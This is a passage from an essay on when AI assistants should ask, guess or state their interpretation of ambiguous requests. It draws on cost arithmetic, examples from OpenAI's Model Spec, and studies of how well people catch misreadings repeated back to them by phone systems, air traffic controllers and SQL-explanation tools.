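The formula also underestimates how long asking takes, because it leaves out cases where the user's reply doesn't clear up the request. If one reply in twenty still leaves the assistant with the wrong interpretation, and it then answers without stating that interpretation, asking takes an average of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 minutes longer. That raises the total from 0.5 to 0.8 minutes, almost the same as stating the interpretation when the assistant misreads one request in five.

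An answer that gives several readings would add only the time it takes to read the extra lines, provided that one line matches what the user meant and the user picks it. For the Georgia salaries, 24 extra words would take about six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, to read. That is less than every figure in the table, but it assumes that users who don't know a mean from a median will pick the right line.

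A statement could help most with the trading-volume question. Suppose half of the people asking want the measure the assistant didn't choose. Growth and decline are both believable, so perhaps nobody would notice the mismatch without a statement. If a statement led half of those people to notice, it would save an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2 minutes per user, twenty times as long as it takes to read.

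By the same reasoning, OpenAI's preference for asking which Giants the user means is harder to justify. A football fan who gets a list of baseball players will notice almost every time, so the expected burden of guessing is about p × c. If the odds are even, asking is better only if it is less than half as much trouble as a repair. But users type much the same words, such as "the football team", whether they are answering a question or correcting a wrong guess, and only half of them would have to correct a guess. Typing time alone therefore doesn't justify asking. Asking is still better if the wrong roster is slow to load or if users find a wrong answer much more annoying than a question, and OpenAI may be right that they do.

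An assistant can't do this arithmetic precisely, because it doesn't know p, and L depends on what the user will do with the answer. The calculation is more useful to a developer, who can estimate typical values for a product and set a default. A tax service has a high L, so it should state more of its assumptions than a trivia app.

### Where to put the statement

OpenAI's Rochester answer states its interpretation in the opening words, "Top colleges in Rochester, New York, include". The last sentence shows that the question was ambiguous by offering to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Someone who stops reading halfway through the list will miss that offer but will still know which Rochester the answer is about.

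For doubts about facts, OpenAI suggests placing a qualifier near the part of the response it applies to, or at the end. Assumptions can also go near the part they affect. If an assumption affects a single number in a long report, it is best stated beside that number, so that a reader who skips to the number sees it. If it affects the whole answer, as "in the US state" does, it should come in the first sentence.

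Suppose the statement comes at the end of the answer and only half of users get that far. The average user then spends 0.05 minutes on the statement, and detection rises only to 65 percent. With one misreading in five, the expected time lost is 1.01 minutes, compared with 0.82 when everyone reads the statement. The time spent reading the statement and the time it saves are both halved, so the net saving is halved too. The end is a better place only if the users who need the statement are more likely than others to keep reading. Misread users who reach it have already read the whole answer before learning that it was for the wrong question, so the repair takes longer.

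OpenAI's product changes could affect where, or whether, its models state the interpretation they assumed. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant to put the most important information first more reliably, which could push a separate statement of the interpretation further down. In March it made GPT-5.3 Instant less likely to use teasing phrases such as "If you want…". Users probably won't miss those, but the sentence about a different Rochester is also an offer at the end of an answer, and training a model to drop the teasing phrases could suppress that sentence too. OpenAI also made the GPT-6 model for free users more concise on the day of the October 2026 Spec update, as Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records.

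On long tasks, an assistant should state its interpretation before it starts work, because Gulati and colleagues found that late corrections to such tasks can lose their value. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show a plan at the start so users can redirect it while it works, which lowers c. An agent told to document its assumptions afterwards could write the same note before starting and keep it in the final report for users who were away.

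### How many assumptions to state

The formula applies to each assumption separately. With the invented figures, a statement saves 2.4 × p minutes, where p is the chance that the assumption is wrong, and takes 0.1 minutes. An assumption is therefore worth stating if p is more than about 4 percent. But the formula doesn't account for users dividing their attention among all the statements in an answer.

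Suppose an answer rests on one doubtful assumption, with a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and four safer ones at 5 percent each. Stating only the doubtful one saves 0.48 minutes and takes 0.1 minutes to read, a net gain of 0.38 minutes. Now suppose the assistant lists all five and users skim the list, so their chance of catching each wrong assumption rises only to 60 percent. Stating the doubtful one now saves 0.16 minutes and stating the other four saves 0.04 each, for a total of 0.32. The list takes 0.5 minutes to read, so stating all five is worse than stating none, even though each would have been worth stating alone.

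These numbers depend on a guess about how much detection falls as the list grows. They still give a reason to start with the assumption that could do the most damage and keep the list short. The other assumptions can go in a note that users can open, or in the agent's log.

A list of points to confirm can easily leave the most important assumptions unmarked, as an example in the October 2025 Spec shows. The user asks for flights from San Francisco to London, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport for March 15 to 18, and tells the assistant to book everything. OpenAI's model response lists six points for the user to approve, but uses "I'll assume" for only one, that the user prefers non-stop flights. The list also includes a total budget of $4,000, although the user hasn't mentioned money. It has the user arriving in London on March 15, but the request could equally mean leaving San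 Francisco that day, and flights on that route usually land the next day. A mistake about the budget or the dates could be far worse for the user than a stopover, yet a user who looks only for the word "assume" would miss both.

The assistant could mark each detail it supplied, or put those details first and leave out whatever the user had already said.

An assistant can also shorten its list of assumptions by assuming less. The advice to write "your nurse" also applies to bigger choices. An assistant that doesn't know whether a recipe is for a vegetarian can suggest a dish without meat, and one that doesn't know which version of a program the user has can give instructions that work in both. OpenAI calls this a "robust answer". This option often has the fewest drawbacks, as long as the answer isn't too general to be useful.

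### When the action can't be undone

When an action can't be undone, c is equal or nearly equal to L, so L − c is about zero. Stating the interpretation after the action then saves little or nothing, though it may prevent the next mistake. To be useful, the statement has to come before the action and give the user time to object or, for anything serious, to approve it.

In an example from the October 2025 Spec, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete six months of old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the assistant to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to offer to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Archiving makes c small again because the user can recover any emails the assistant wrongly judged to be promotional. A statement such as "I archived 340 emails from shops" then becomes useful. OpenAI also recommends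 backups and trial runs before irreversible steps.

OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial steps could teach users to approve everything automatically. It therefore lets the assistant take actions that a request logically requires without pausing, as long as it mentions them, but requires the user's approval for actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. When the assistant asks for confirmation of a sensitive or irreversible action, it should say what information it will send and to whom, because a user asked only "Shall I send it?" would say yes even if the address was wrong.

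A developer can set the threshold for each tool separately. The *GPT-5 Prompting Guide* recommends that a shopping agent's payment tool have a much lower uncertainty threshold for asking the user than its search tool, and that a coding agent's tool for deleting files have a much lower one than its tool for searching them. This makes sense because a wrong payment takes longer to fix than a wrong search. If a wrong payment takes two hours to sort out and a question takes half a minute, the agent should ask whenever it has more than about a 0.4 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong search wastes six seconds, the agent should never ask before searching, because the question would take longer than the mistake.

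The October 2026 revision gives users more say over such precautions. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Users tired of confirmations may now be able to turn some of them off. That is reasonable for archiving newsletters, but riskier if a user gives the instruction while tidying an inbox and the agent still follows it a week later when paying a bill.

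## Whether people correct a misreading they hear repeated back

A stated interpretation protects users only if they object when it is wrong. For years, designers of telephone services relied on callers to correct the system when it repeated back something it had misheard. Recordings of those calls show how often callers did so, and recordings from air traffic control show how often trained listeners do.

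### Correcting a wrong detail inside a question

Krahmer and colleagues had 20 people call two Dutch train timetable services three times each, for 120 calls in total. One service always asked callers to confirm what it had heard. The other mostly repeated what it had heard in its next question. In one call, a person asked for a train from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the service replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller repeated the request and added a time, and the service then asked about a trip to Utrecht.

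The question about Winsum presupposes, or takes for granted without asserting, that the caller wants to go there. Any direct answer, such as "on Saturday", accepts the mistake. "No" doesn't answer "On what day?", so the caller has to reject the premise, name the right station, and still give the day at some point. If the service asks "So you want to travel to Winsum?", a plain "no" is enough to reject the mistake.

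The extra work shows in the length of callers' replies. After an implicit confirmation with a mistake in it, callers used an average of 7.12 words, compared with 3.21 when the repeated detail was right. After an explicit confirmation, a mistake raised the average only from 1.68 to 3.44 words. Only 15 percent of spoken replies to faulty implicit confirmations included a word like "no". Callers usually just gave the correct detail again.

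Callers said nothing after 10.3 percent of faulty implicit confirmations and 3.4 percent of correct ones, although each figure represents only three silent turns. One caller who wanted to travel on the first day of Christmas heard the service ask for a time on July 12 and stayed silent. The service apologized for not understanding and again asked for a time on July 12.

Krahmer and colleagues found that 92 percent of callers who spoke after a faulty implicit confirmation corrected something, but they had already excluded exchanges that would have lowered this figure. They set aside 44 of the 487 exchanges in which a service checked a detail, including those in which the caller accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. They don't report how many errors callers accepted, but it was at most 34, because the number of problem-free exchanges rose from 298 to 332 when they put the 44 back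 for a later analysis and counted accepted errors as problem-free. If all 34 were accepted errors after implicit confirmations, callers let about half of those errors through, whereas if none were, callers caught most of them.

Callers in the study reacted in much the same way whether the service had misheard them or had wrongly assumed that they wanted to travel that day. An AI assistant doesn't mishear typed words, but it often assumes details, so the callers' reactions may still be relevant even though most of the mistakes began with speech recognition. With only 29 faulty implicit confirmations, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of mistake.

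*User Responses to Speech Recognition Errors* (Choularton and Dale, 2004) describes a 1993 analysis of a flight information system that made 103 recognition errors. Users did not try to repair 35 percent of them, but that share includes both errors that users missed and cases where the conversation had broken down.

### How often callers objected

A clearer count comes from RoomLine, a telephone service for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. In the mid-2000s, its developers reviewed 449 recorded calls, noted what each caller wanted, and checked whether the caller tried to correct a wrong detail in the next turn.

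RoomLine repeated details in three ways. It could ask outright, as in "Did you say 10 a.m.?" It could repeat the detail while asking its next question, as in "starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" It also mentioned details in passing, as when it told a caller it had found three rooms on Monday between 2 and 4 p.m. and asked whether they wanted a small or a large one.

| How RoomLine repeated the detail | Wrong details | Corrected in the next turn | Share of all details that were right | Share right when the caller made no correction |
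|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked outright | 279 | 90% | 81% | 98% |
| Repeated it on the way to the next question | 229 | 48% | 71% | 82% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 457 | 30% | 86% | 89% |

An AI assistant that writes "in the US state" in the middle of an answer is doing something close to what RoomLine did in the last row, where callers corrected fewer than a third of the mistakes. That row may make callers look less attentive than they were, because RoomLine could mention the same wrong detail in several prompts, and someone who had let it pass once had little reason to object the next time. The three rows also cover different details, so the way RoomLine repeated them may not explain the whole difference in correction rates.

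Callers may also have noticed mistakes and decided not to correct them. If RoomLine wrongly recorded that someone needed a whiteboard, that person could still book a suitable room for Friday at ten. The developers examined the 118 mistakes that callers let pass when RoomLine repeated them on the way to its next question. Callers corrected 49 of these later in the call, and 47 of the 49 would have spoiled the booking. They never corrected 14 others that also mattered.

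These counts imply that callers never fixed between 8 and 23 percent of serious mistakes. The figure is a range because callers corrected another 111 mistakes immediately, and the developers didn't report how many of those were serious. If all of them were, callers never fixed 14 of 172 serious mistakes. If none were, callers never fixed 14 of 61. Even 23 percent is far lower than the 52 percent that callers failed to correct at once.

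So people seem to concentrate on the details they need, which is encouraging for the practice of stating interpretations. But many callers made their corrections later in an ongoing conversation, and a person who asks an AI assistant for a salary figure may have no reason to say anything more after the answer.

The callers were also taking part in a study, making bookings that the developers had set. Choularton and Dale point out that people testing a research system are more likely to give in to its mistakes than people with something at stake. Someone who needs to fly to Boston will keep objecting to Austin or hang up. By this argument, RoomLine's figures may be too low for users who care about the answer, though they may be about right for someone who is only mildly curious.

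### Taking silence for agreement

When RoomLine repeated a detail while asking its next question, it applied a simple rule to the user's reply. It rejected the detail if it recognized a word such as "no", unless the question was itself a yes-or-no question, and it replaced the detail if it recognized a new value. It treated every other reply as agreement and raised its confidence in the detail to 0.95, where 1 would mean certainty.

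RoomLine mostly repeated details in this way when its confidence in them was between 0.5 and 0.8. A caller who answered "until noon" and ignored the wrong starting time could therefore raise RoomLine's confidence in that time to near certainty.

In the developers' counts, RoomLine repeated 554 correct details and 229 wrong ones as it moved on to its next question. Callers didn't correct 552 of the correct details and 118 of the wrong ones, so 552 of the 670 uncorrected details, or 82 percent, were right. The rule's confidence of 0.95 implies one mistake in 20, but the actual rate was more than one in six.

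Speech recognition errors made this worse. Callers used a word such as "no" in 33 percent of their replies to wrong details, but RoomLine recognized such a word in only 27 percent of those replies. It could treat some of the objections it misheard as agreement.

A short formula shows what silence is worth more generally. Let p be the chance of a misreading and d the share of misreadings that users correct. Assuming that users never object to a correct reading, the chance that an uncorrected reading is wrong is

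p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose an assistant misreads one request in five. If users correct 90 percent of its misreadings, an uncorrected reading has only a 2 percent chance of being wrong. If they correct 30 percent, the chance is 15 percent, so the lack of an objection is very weak evidence that the assistant read the request correctly.

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, replaced such fixed rules with a model trained on recorded conversations. The model used the system's earlier confidence and the user's response to estimate how likely a detail was to be right. It significantly outperformed the rules that most spoken dialogue systems used. The researchers later found a small flaw in how they had selected the model's inputs, but tests on several problems suggested it made little difference.

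AI assistants can make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant gives the median salary "in the US state" and the user then asks about house prices. The assistant may treat the state as settled for the rest of the conversation, even though the user might have skipped those words. A developer who assumes the assistant read the request correctly in every conversation without a complaint will likewise overestimate how well it understands people.

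### Getting back on track

Callers who notice a mistake still have to get the system to accept a correction. In *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs*, Shin, Narayanan and colleagues (2002) examined how people recovered from errors in conversations with flight-booking systems. People who discovered an error through an implicit confirmation were less likely to recover, and took longer, than those who discovered one in other ways, such as hearing the system reject what they had said or repeat its question. According to Goldberg, Ostendorf and Kirchhoff in *The Impact of Response Wording in Error Correction Subdialogs*, implicit confirmations also did worse than explicit ones.

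This finding covers only people who had already noticed the error, so it has no bearing on the detection rate. It does count against implicit confirmation as a way to correct mistakes. The sample was fairly small. Choularton and Dale report that it had 141 dialogues with 235 stretches of trouble, and that people recovered from 78 percent of these stretches.

The difference has at least two possible explanations, with different implications for AI assistants. Callers may find it hard to deny a presupposition, as they did with the train services, or the systems may have been bad at dealing with corrections. When a system reports that it didn't understand, it hasn't stored a wrong city and can process the request again. But when it responds with "What day do you want to fly to Newark?", it has already stored the wrong city and is set up to process a date. If the caller then says "New York",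 the system has to recognize the words and determine that they replace the earlier destination.

Speech recognition is also more likely to fail just after it has failed. Krahmer and colleagues cite a study in which the chance of a recognition error was 16 percent after a correctly recognized utterance and 44 percent after a misrecognized one, probably because callers exaggerate their pronunciation once they notice the system has had trouble. Goldberg and colleagues found that the systems recognized callers' words better when they rephrased a request than when they repeated it exactly.

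This second explanation mostly doesn't apply to typed chat. If a current AI assistant gives a figure for the US state and the user replies "no, the country", the assistant should have no trouble understanding. The caller's difficulty with presuppositions also largely disappears, because the assistant hasn't asked a question that needs an answer. People who notice a misreading in chat should therefore find it easier to fix than Shin and colleagues' callers did.

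### Trained listeners miss mistakes too

Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions over the radio, and the pilots repeat them back. The controller, like an assistant's user, knows the original instruction and has to notice if the repeated version is different. Unlike most users, controllers are trained and required to do this, and they have an obvious reason to take it seriously.

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of recordings from eight US control centres. Controllers issued 3,576 instructions, and pilots made 27 errors in repeating them. Controllers missed three of those errors, or 11 percent. With so few errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 29 percent.

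In one of the three, the controller had told a pilot to maintain 200 knots and had given an air pressure setting for the altimeter, the instrument that shows altitude. The pilot repeated the speed as 300 knots and also got the setting wrong. The controller corrected the setting, which came last, but missed the speed. A single case is weak evidence, but a user might likewise correct one assumption and overlook another when an assistant lists several.

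Controllers did worse with call signs, the names that identify aircraft. On 29 occasions, a pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and in 18 of these neither corrected it. None of the mix-ups caused a serious problem, and controllers had other ways to recognize an aircraft, including the pilot's voice and the information in front of them.

Other studies report much higher failure rates. Cardosi cites recordings in which controllers guiding aircraft near airports corrected only half of pilots' readback errors. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites 40 percent uncorrected for control towers. The highest rate, 92 percent, comes from *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006). In about 52 hours of busy traffic at five US facilities,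 controllers left 665 of 723 errors uncorrected.

Much of that 92 percent comes from strict scoring. Prinzo and colleagues counted an error whenever a pilot left out part of an instruction, such as the word "heading" before the number. These omissions made up 64 percent of the errors, and controllers corrected only about 2 percent of them. Wrong numbers are a better test, because the pilot has said something that contradicts the instruction. Controllers corrected 38 of 128 wrong numbers, or 30 percent. They corrected 17 of 42 wrong radio frequencies, but only 4 of 13 wrong altitudes.

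Even those figures measure only how often controllers corrected errors, and controllers may have noticed others without correcting them. A controller can see an aircraft's altitude on a display and may wait to see what the pilot does. Chen and colleagues describe an exchange in which a pilot didn't repeat an instruction to turn right. The controller didn't pursue it, perhaps because a right turn was clearly the quickest way to the runway. They also estimate that only one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) occurs for every 163,000 errors that controllers leave uncorrected. Like RoomLine's callers, controllers seem to let many harmless differences pass.

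Harmless differences explain only some of the missed errors. Cardosi attributes some of the difficulty to expectation, since people tend to hear what they expect to hear. The controller may also be thinking about the next instruction while the pilot is still repeating the last one. Expectation could similarly cause a user who asked about Georgia, meaning the country, to miss the words "US state".

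Chen and colleagues were designing a system to help controllers catch these errors. It would transcribe both sides of the exchange, compare them and raise an alert if they didn't match. The ten former controllers they consulted wanted the screen to show the instruction and the pilot's version with the difference marked. They also liked the idea of delaying the alert in case the controller corrected the mistake first.

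A computer can compare "200 knots" with "300 knots" because both are on the recording. It can't check an assistant's interpretation of a question about salaries in Georgia the same way, because the question and the answer may both contain "Georgia" and only the user knows which one they meant. The assistant can still use part of the design by making the words it added, such as "US state" and "median", easier to see than the words it repeated.

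### From the telephone to written chat

People might catch more misreadings in written chat than the 30 or 48 percent caught in RoomLine, because chat removes several obstacles that callers and controllers face. A spoken detail is gone in a second, while a written sentence stays on the screen and the user can return to it when a figure looks odd. The user also has nobody waiting for them to speak and no follow-up question to distract them from the mistake.

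Other differences may make a misreading easier to miss on a screen than over the telephone. The answer competes with the stated interpretation for attention, and a user who wants a number can find it without reading the words around it, whereas a caller has to listen to the whole prompt to learn what to say next. Text that stays on the screen helps only people who look at it, so experiments that show people wrong assumptions on a screen are a better guide than any telephone study.

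Callers and controllers also had an advantage over many AI users because they knew the right answer. The person travelling to Reuver knew that Winsum was wrong, but a user may not know whether they need a mean or a median. The telephone figures are therefore more relevant to mistakes about places, dates and names than to mistakes about technical choices.

People may also discover a mistake only when they see its consequences. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes a person who typed commands to copy two files into a directory called "public". The person had forgotten to create the directory, so the computer copied the first file to a new file named "public" and then overwrote it with the second. It showed only its usual prompt after each command, so the person didn't find out until later. Brennan notes that users who have had this happen soon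 learn to list a directory's contents after copying files. A stated interpretation could save them that step, but only if they have learned to read it.

The telephone results suggest that developers should be cautious about assuming a high detection rate. With the invented times used earlier to compare the policies, asking becomes faster than stating once the chance of a misreading exceeds about 11 percent, provided that users catch 80 percent of stated misreadings. RoomLine's callers caught only 48 percent when it repeated details on the way to its next question, and 30 percent when it mentioned details in passing. At those rates, the threshold falls to about 6.5 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

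When RoomLine asked callers outright, they corrected 90 percent of wrong details, but it waited for a reply before going on. An assistant that ends its answer with "Did you mean the US state?" may get fewer corrections, because someone who already has a salary figure can close the window without answering. The question is still easier to notice than a phrase inside a sentence, and "no" is enough to correct a mistake.

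## Whether people catch wrong assumptions shown on a screen

Several research groups have measured how well people catch wrong assumptions shown on a screen. Most studied software that turns a typed question into a calculation or database search, where a wrong assumption leads to a wrong answer that researchers can score.

### Assumptions that people can edit

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) began by watching 15 people who regularly analyse data. Each spent about an hour on one job, such as merging five years of national happiness scores, using ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. Of their 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption ChatGPT had made. One person, for instance, had to explain that a row of data could belong to several classes, not just the closest one.

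People used about one prompt in eight to correct assumptions. The share of wrong assumptions they caught is unknown, because nobody counted the ones they missed. They could easily have missed some, because they often had to infer the assumptions from the code, and a response averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of commentary. Over about 20 responses, they lost track of the accumulated assumptions and asked for an undo button.

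The researchers then built three tools on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that listed the model's assumptions in plain language. The first showed a list that users couldn't edit and immediately wrote and ran code for the whole task, so users could correct the assumptions only by typing another message. The second, Phasewise, listed assumptions about each relevant column of data, followed by a plan, and let users edit both before it wrote any code. The third, Stepwise, broke the task into small steps, each with its own editable assumptions and code.

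Eighteen people who could program in Python did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that the AI would fail, and it failed all ten trial runs of each task on each tool. Every task contained two problems. In one task, the user asks for the top five highly rated products by Nivea. The AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and failed to clean up the ratings column. The first problem is close to a misreading, since "Nivea" could mean one label or the whole family of brands, while the second is an ordinary data mistake. The study doesn't report results for the two kinds of problem separately.

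Participants told the experimenter when they thought they had a correct result. In 31 of the 108 attempts, they said this when a problem remained, and the experimenter gave them a hint.

| Tool | Attempts | Hints needed | Attempts that failed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 36 | 13 | 1 | 9 minutes |
| Phasewise | 36 | 10 | 2 | 11 minutes |
| Stepwise | 36 | 8 | 4 | 10 minutes |

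People needed fewer hints when they could edit the assumptions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the tools were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 60 percent of the time (p = .606). The study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Researchers would need roughly 160 attempts per tool to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap as large as the one between 13 and 8 hints, assuming the attempts are independent.

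People felt significantly more in control with the two editable tools and found checking easier. The hints don't establish that editable assumptions greatly improved detection, though a developer who relied on user ratings might conclude that they did.

All three tools displayed their assumptions, so the experiment compares editable assumptions with fixed ones. It doesn't show whether people catch more misreadings when an assistant states its assumptions than when it doesn't.

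The 31 misses are still worrying, because nearly everything in the study favoured detection. The researchers had told participants that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes, and the experimenter had explained the relevant columns. The 108 attempts contained two problems each, or 216 in total. If each hint covered one problem, participants dealt with at most 86 percent of them unaided. Someone who can't read code and expects the answer to be right would presumably catch fewer.

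With every tool, people relied on reading the code and inspecting the tables it produced, so the lists of assumptions don't seem to have been the main way they found problems, either. Two people found the assumptions or the plan too vague about how the AI would handle or calculate something. Phasewise showed statistics about the genre column beside the assumptions, which is how another person noticed that a list of Korean dramas included "Unknown" as a genre. An assistant could do something similar by showing a few of the rows it counted.

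Several people also wanted to see a result before they read or edited anything, and one preferred to go back only "if the result was nonsense". That saves effort, but it catches a misreading only when the result looks odd, which it wouldn't for the trading-volume question.

### Plain-language explanations of a database query

Many databases accept questions only in SQL, a formal query language. Software can translate an ordinary question into SQL, but a user who doesn't know SQL can't tell from the query how the software interpreted their question. An explanation of the query in plain words serves as a detailed statement of that interpretation.

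In *DIY*, Narechania, Fourney and colleagues describe the "Debug-It-Yourself" tool, which shows how the words in a question correspond to parts of the query, explains the query, and runs it on a small sample of the data so that users can check the result by hand. They watched 12 people use it in an exploratory study in 2021. Other researchers later measured how much it helped.

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, gave 26 people real queries that three translation models had got wrong. Each person had 45 minutes to repair as many as possible, and the software randomly varied the help they received. Sometimes they could only edit the SQL. Otherwise they also had DIY's step-by-step explanation, a diagram from SQLVis, or MISP, a dialogue system in which users answer questions about parts of the query.

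| Method | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| DIY | 56% | 111 seconds |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 seconds |
| MISP | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On easy queries, the extra help slowed people down. They took 32 seconds with direct editing, 56 with DIY and 96 with MISP.

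Explanations may have helped more than these poor results suggest. Ning and colleagues counted an attempt as direct editing if the person ignored the tool they were given. SQL experts used DIY on 53 percent of the queries where it was available, while novices used it on 86 percent. The DIY results therefore probably include more of the people who would have struggled without it.

The study also measured repair, so someone who saw a mistake but couldn't fix it counted the same as someone who never noticed. Most participants said DIY helped them find the wrong part of a query, but only about half found it useful for fixing one. Its menus let them replace one item with another but not add a missing condition. With a chat assistant, a user who spots a misreading can type what they meant.

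Ning and colleagues conclude that people did better on self-contained mistakes, such as a wrong value in a condition. This would suggest that people are more likely to catch a wrong assumption about a year or a place, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. One breakdown shows people repairing 61 percent of queries with wrong values, and another shows 33 percent.

A later tool produced much better results. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes software that explains a query as numbered steps and lets the user rewrite any step in ordinary words. In the paper's example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022, and one step reads "Keep the records where month is January". The user changes this to January through March. The software has also ignored the year, so the user adds a step for 2022. The missing year is harder to catch than the wrong month because no step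 mentions it.

Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid, DIY and MISP. They had ten minutes with each tool for up to eight tasks. All three tools used the same translation model.

| Tool | Tasks completed (of 8) | Completed tasks that were correct | Confidence in the final query (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 3.79 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 5.29 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 6.42 |

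In the remaining completed tasks, people accepted a wrong query as right. The first query was correct in about half of the tasks with each tool. If that was also true of the completed tasks, and people left correct queries alone, then roughly 90 percent of the queries that started out wrong with MISP were still wrong when people accepted them, compared with roughly 63 percent with DIY and 29 percent with SQLucid.

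By that estimate, SQLucid's users caught and fixed about 70 percent of wrong queries, while RoomLine's callers corrected 30 or 48 percent of mistakes at once when it didn't ask them outright. But SQLucid's researchers were testing their own design, and their participants had a written task to check the query against.

The comparison with MISP is closer than most to a test of stated against hidden interpretations, because the researchers left the explanation panel out of MISP's screen and users saw multiple-choice questions instead. But MISP also gave users weaker ways to correct a query, so the missing explanation may account for only part of the gap.

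A follow-up with eight people suggests that most of the gain in accuracy came from the written explanations. SQLucid also highlights the data that each step refers to and shows the result after each step. People got 82 percent of their completed tasks right without these two features and 84 percent with them. The features did make people more confident and faster, with the number of completed tasks rising from 4.9 to 6.4. A chat assistant can write a plain explanation without any special displays.

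A much shorter explanation may be enough for simple questions. Von Däniken describes turning a query back into an ordinary question, such as "What are the names of movies with maximum popularity?" Users then say whether it means the same as the question they asked, and their answers were a good guide to whether the query was correct. The restated question is about as long as a stated interpretation, but users are asked for a yes or no. That makes it explicit confirmation, which telephone callers also handled best.

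### Mistakes planted in a chatbot's answer

Zheng and colleagues measured detection more directly, in an experiment where an assistant recommended purchases and plans that broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and a faulty answer proposed an installation that would take two weeks. The answers were about 200 words long, and the researchers had told all participants to judge them against the requirements.

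People whom the assistant hadn't questioned first responded to 38 percent of the faulty answers with a request that named the mistake. After the experiment, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether people had noticed it at the time. This group said they had for 50 percent of the faulty answers. The second figure may be too high, since some people may have only come to believe they had noticed a mistake after hearing about it. Both figures are low considering that 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

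Detecting these mistakes is similar to checking a stated interpretation, where users must compare a phrase in the answer with what they already know they want. The mistakes weren't strictly misreadings, though, because the requirements were clear.

Across both groups, people still kept the faulty paragraph 24 percent of the time when they said they had noticed the specific mistake. When they only suspected that something was wrong, they kept it 90 percent of the time, almost as often as when they noticed nothing (92 percent). An assistant that writes "this depends on how your question is interpreted" might produce that kind of suspicion, and this result suggests that suspicion alone has little effect on whether people reject a mistake.

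Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested whether people judge a chatbot's figures better when they can see how it calculated them. Their tool lets a user point at a number and see the steps behind it, such as which website visitors the chatbot counted. In each of two experiments, 90 people rated the accuracy of statements shown with these steps, with computer code or with no explanation.

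When every statement was correct, people who saw the steps rated the statements as more accurate than people who saw no explanation did. In the second experiment, some statements contained planted errors, including missing filters, which make a figure count more visitors than it should. People rated these statements as less accurate when they saw the steps than when they saw code or no explanation.

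That is the pattern a developer would want, but the software had already checked each statement against the data and marked the wrong ones in red. People may have just believed the marking. Software can flag a sentence that disagrees with a calculation, but it can't flag an assumption that differs from what the user meant.

Showing people how an assistant read their request can also make them more confident that it followed the request. In an experiment in *AInimation* (2026), people rated how sure they were that an AI had followed a particular instruction. Their confidence was 0.62 points higher on a five-point scale when an animation linked the prompt to the response. Every response was correct, so the confidence was justified, but the experiment didn't test whether people catch mistakes. The animation would do harm if it also made people more confident in wrong responses.

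None of these experiments tested the same wrong answer with and without a statement of the assumed interpretation. Researchers could do this by adapting the materials that Zheng and colleagues used. They could give people a goal, such as finding out whether more shares are changing hands, and show everyone an answer about dollar volume. One group would see "trading volume grew by 6 percent a year", another "counted in dollars, trading volume grew by 6 percent a year", and a third the second version with "not in shares" added. The detection rate would be the percentage of each group that objected.

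The detection rates measured so far may be too high for everyday use, because the participants met so many mistakes. Every query was wrong in the study by Ning and colleagues, and two in three recommendations were faulty in the one by Zheng and colleagues. By contrast, a system built on GPT-4 answered 87 percent of the test questions correctly in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023), and newer models are much stronger. People who rarely see mistakes get less practice at catching them and may stop looking. On the other hand, real users may catch more mistakes because they care more about the answer than paid participants do, and know their own intentions better than participants know a scenario someone else wrote.

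### Wording that makes a misreading visible

A stated assumption has to be specific enough for users to see when it differs from what they meant. In a real chat described by Law and colleagues, Google's Gemini gave 31.3 percent as the share of "users" who left an online shop between filling a cart and starting to pay. The data covered mobile visitors from South Africa, of whom 67.3 percent put something in a cart and 36 percent reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 points. A manager who wants to know what share of people with something in their cart gave up needs 31.3 ÷ 67.3, or about 47 percent. "31 percent of users" could describe either measure, but "31 percent of all mobile visitors from South Africa" would let the manager see that this is not the one they wanted.

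Repeating the user's words can hide a problem even from an expert. In *SQLucid*, the first author used the tool on 100 tasks and got 89 right. Five of the failures came from the author's misunderstandings. One task mentioned French citizens, and the author accepted a query that searched for the citizenship "French" because nothing looked wrong when the wording matched the request. The database recorded the citizenship as "France". Tian and colleagues suggest that the software could show how its terms match the contents of the database.

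None of these studies varied only the wording of a statement. The low rejection rate among people who merely suspected a mistake indirectly supports concrete wording.

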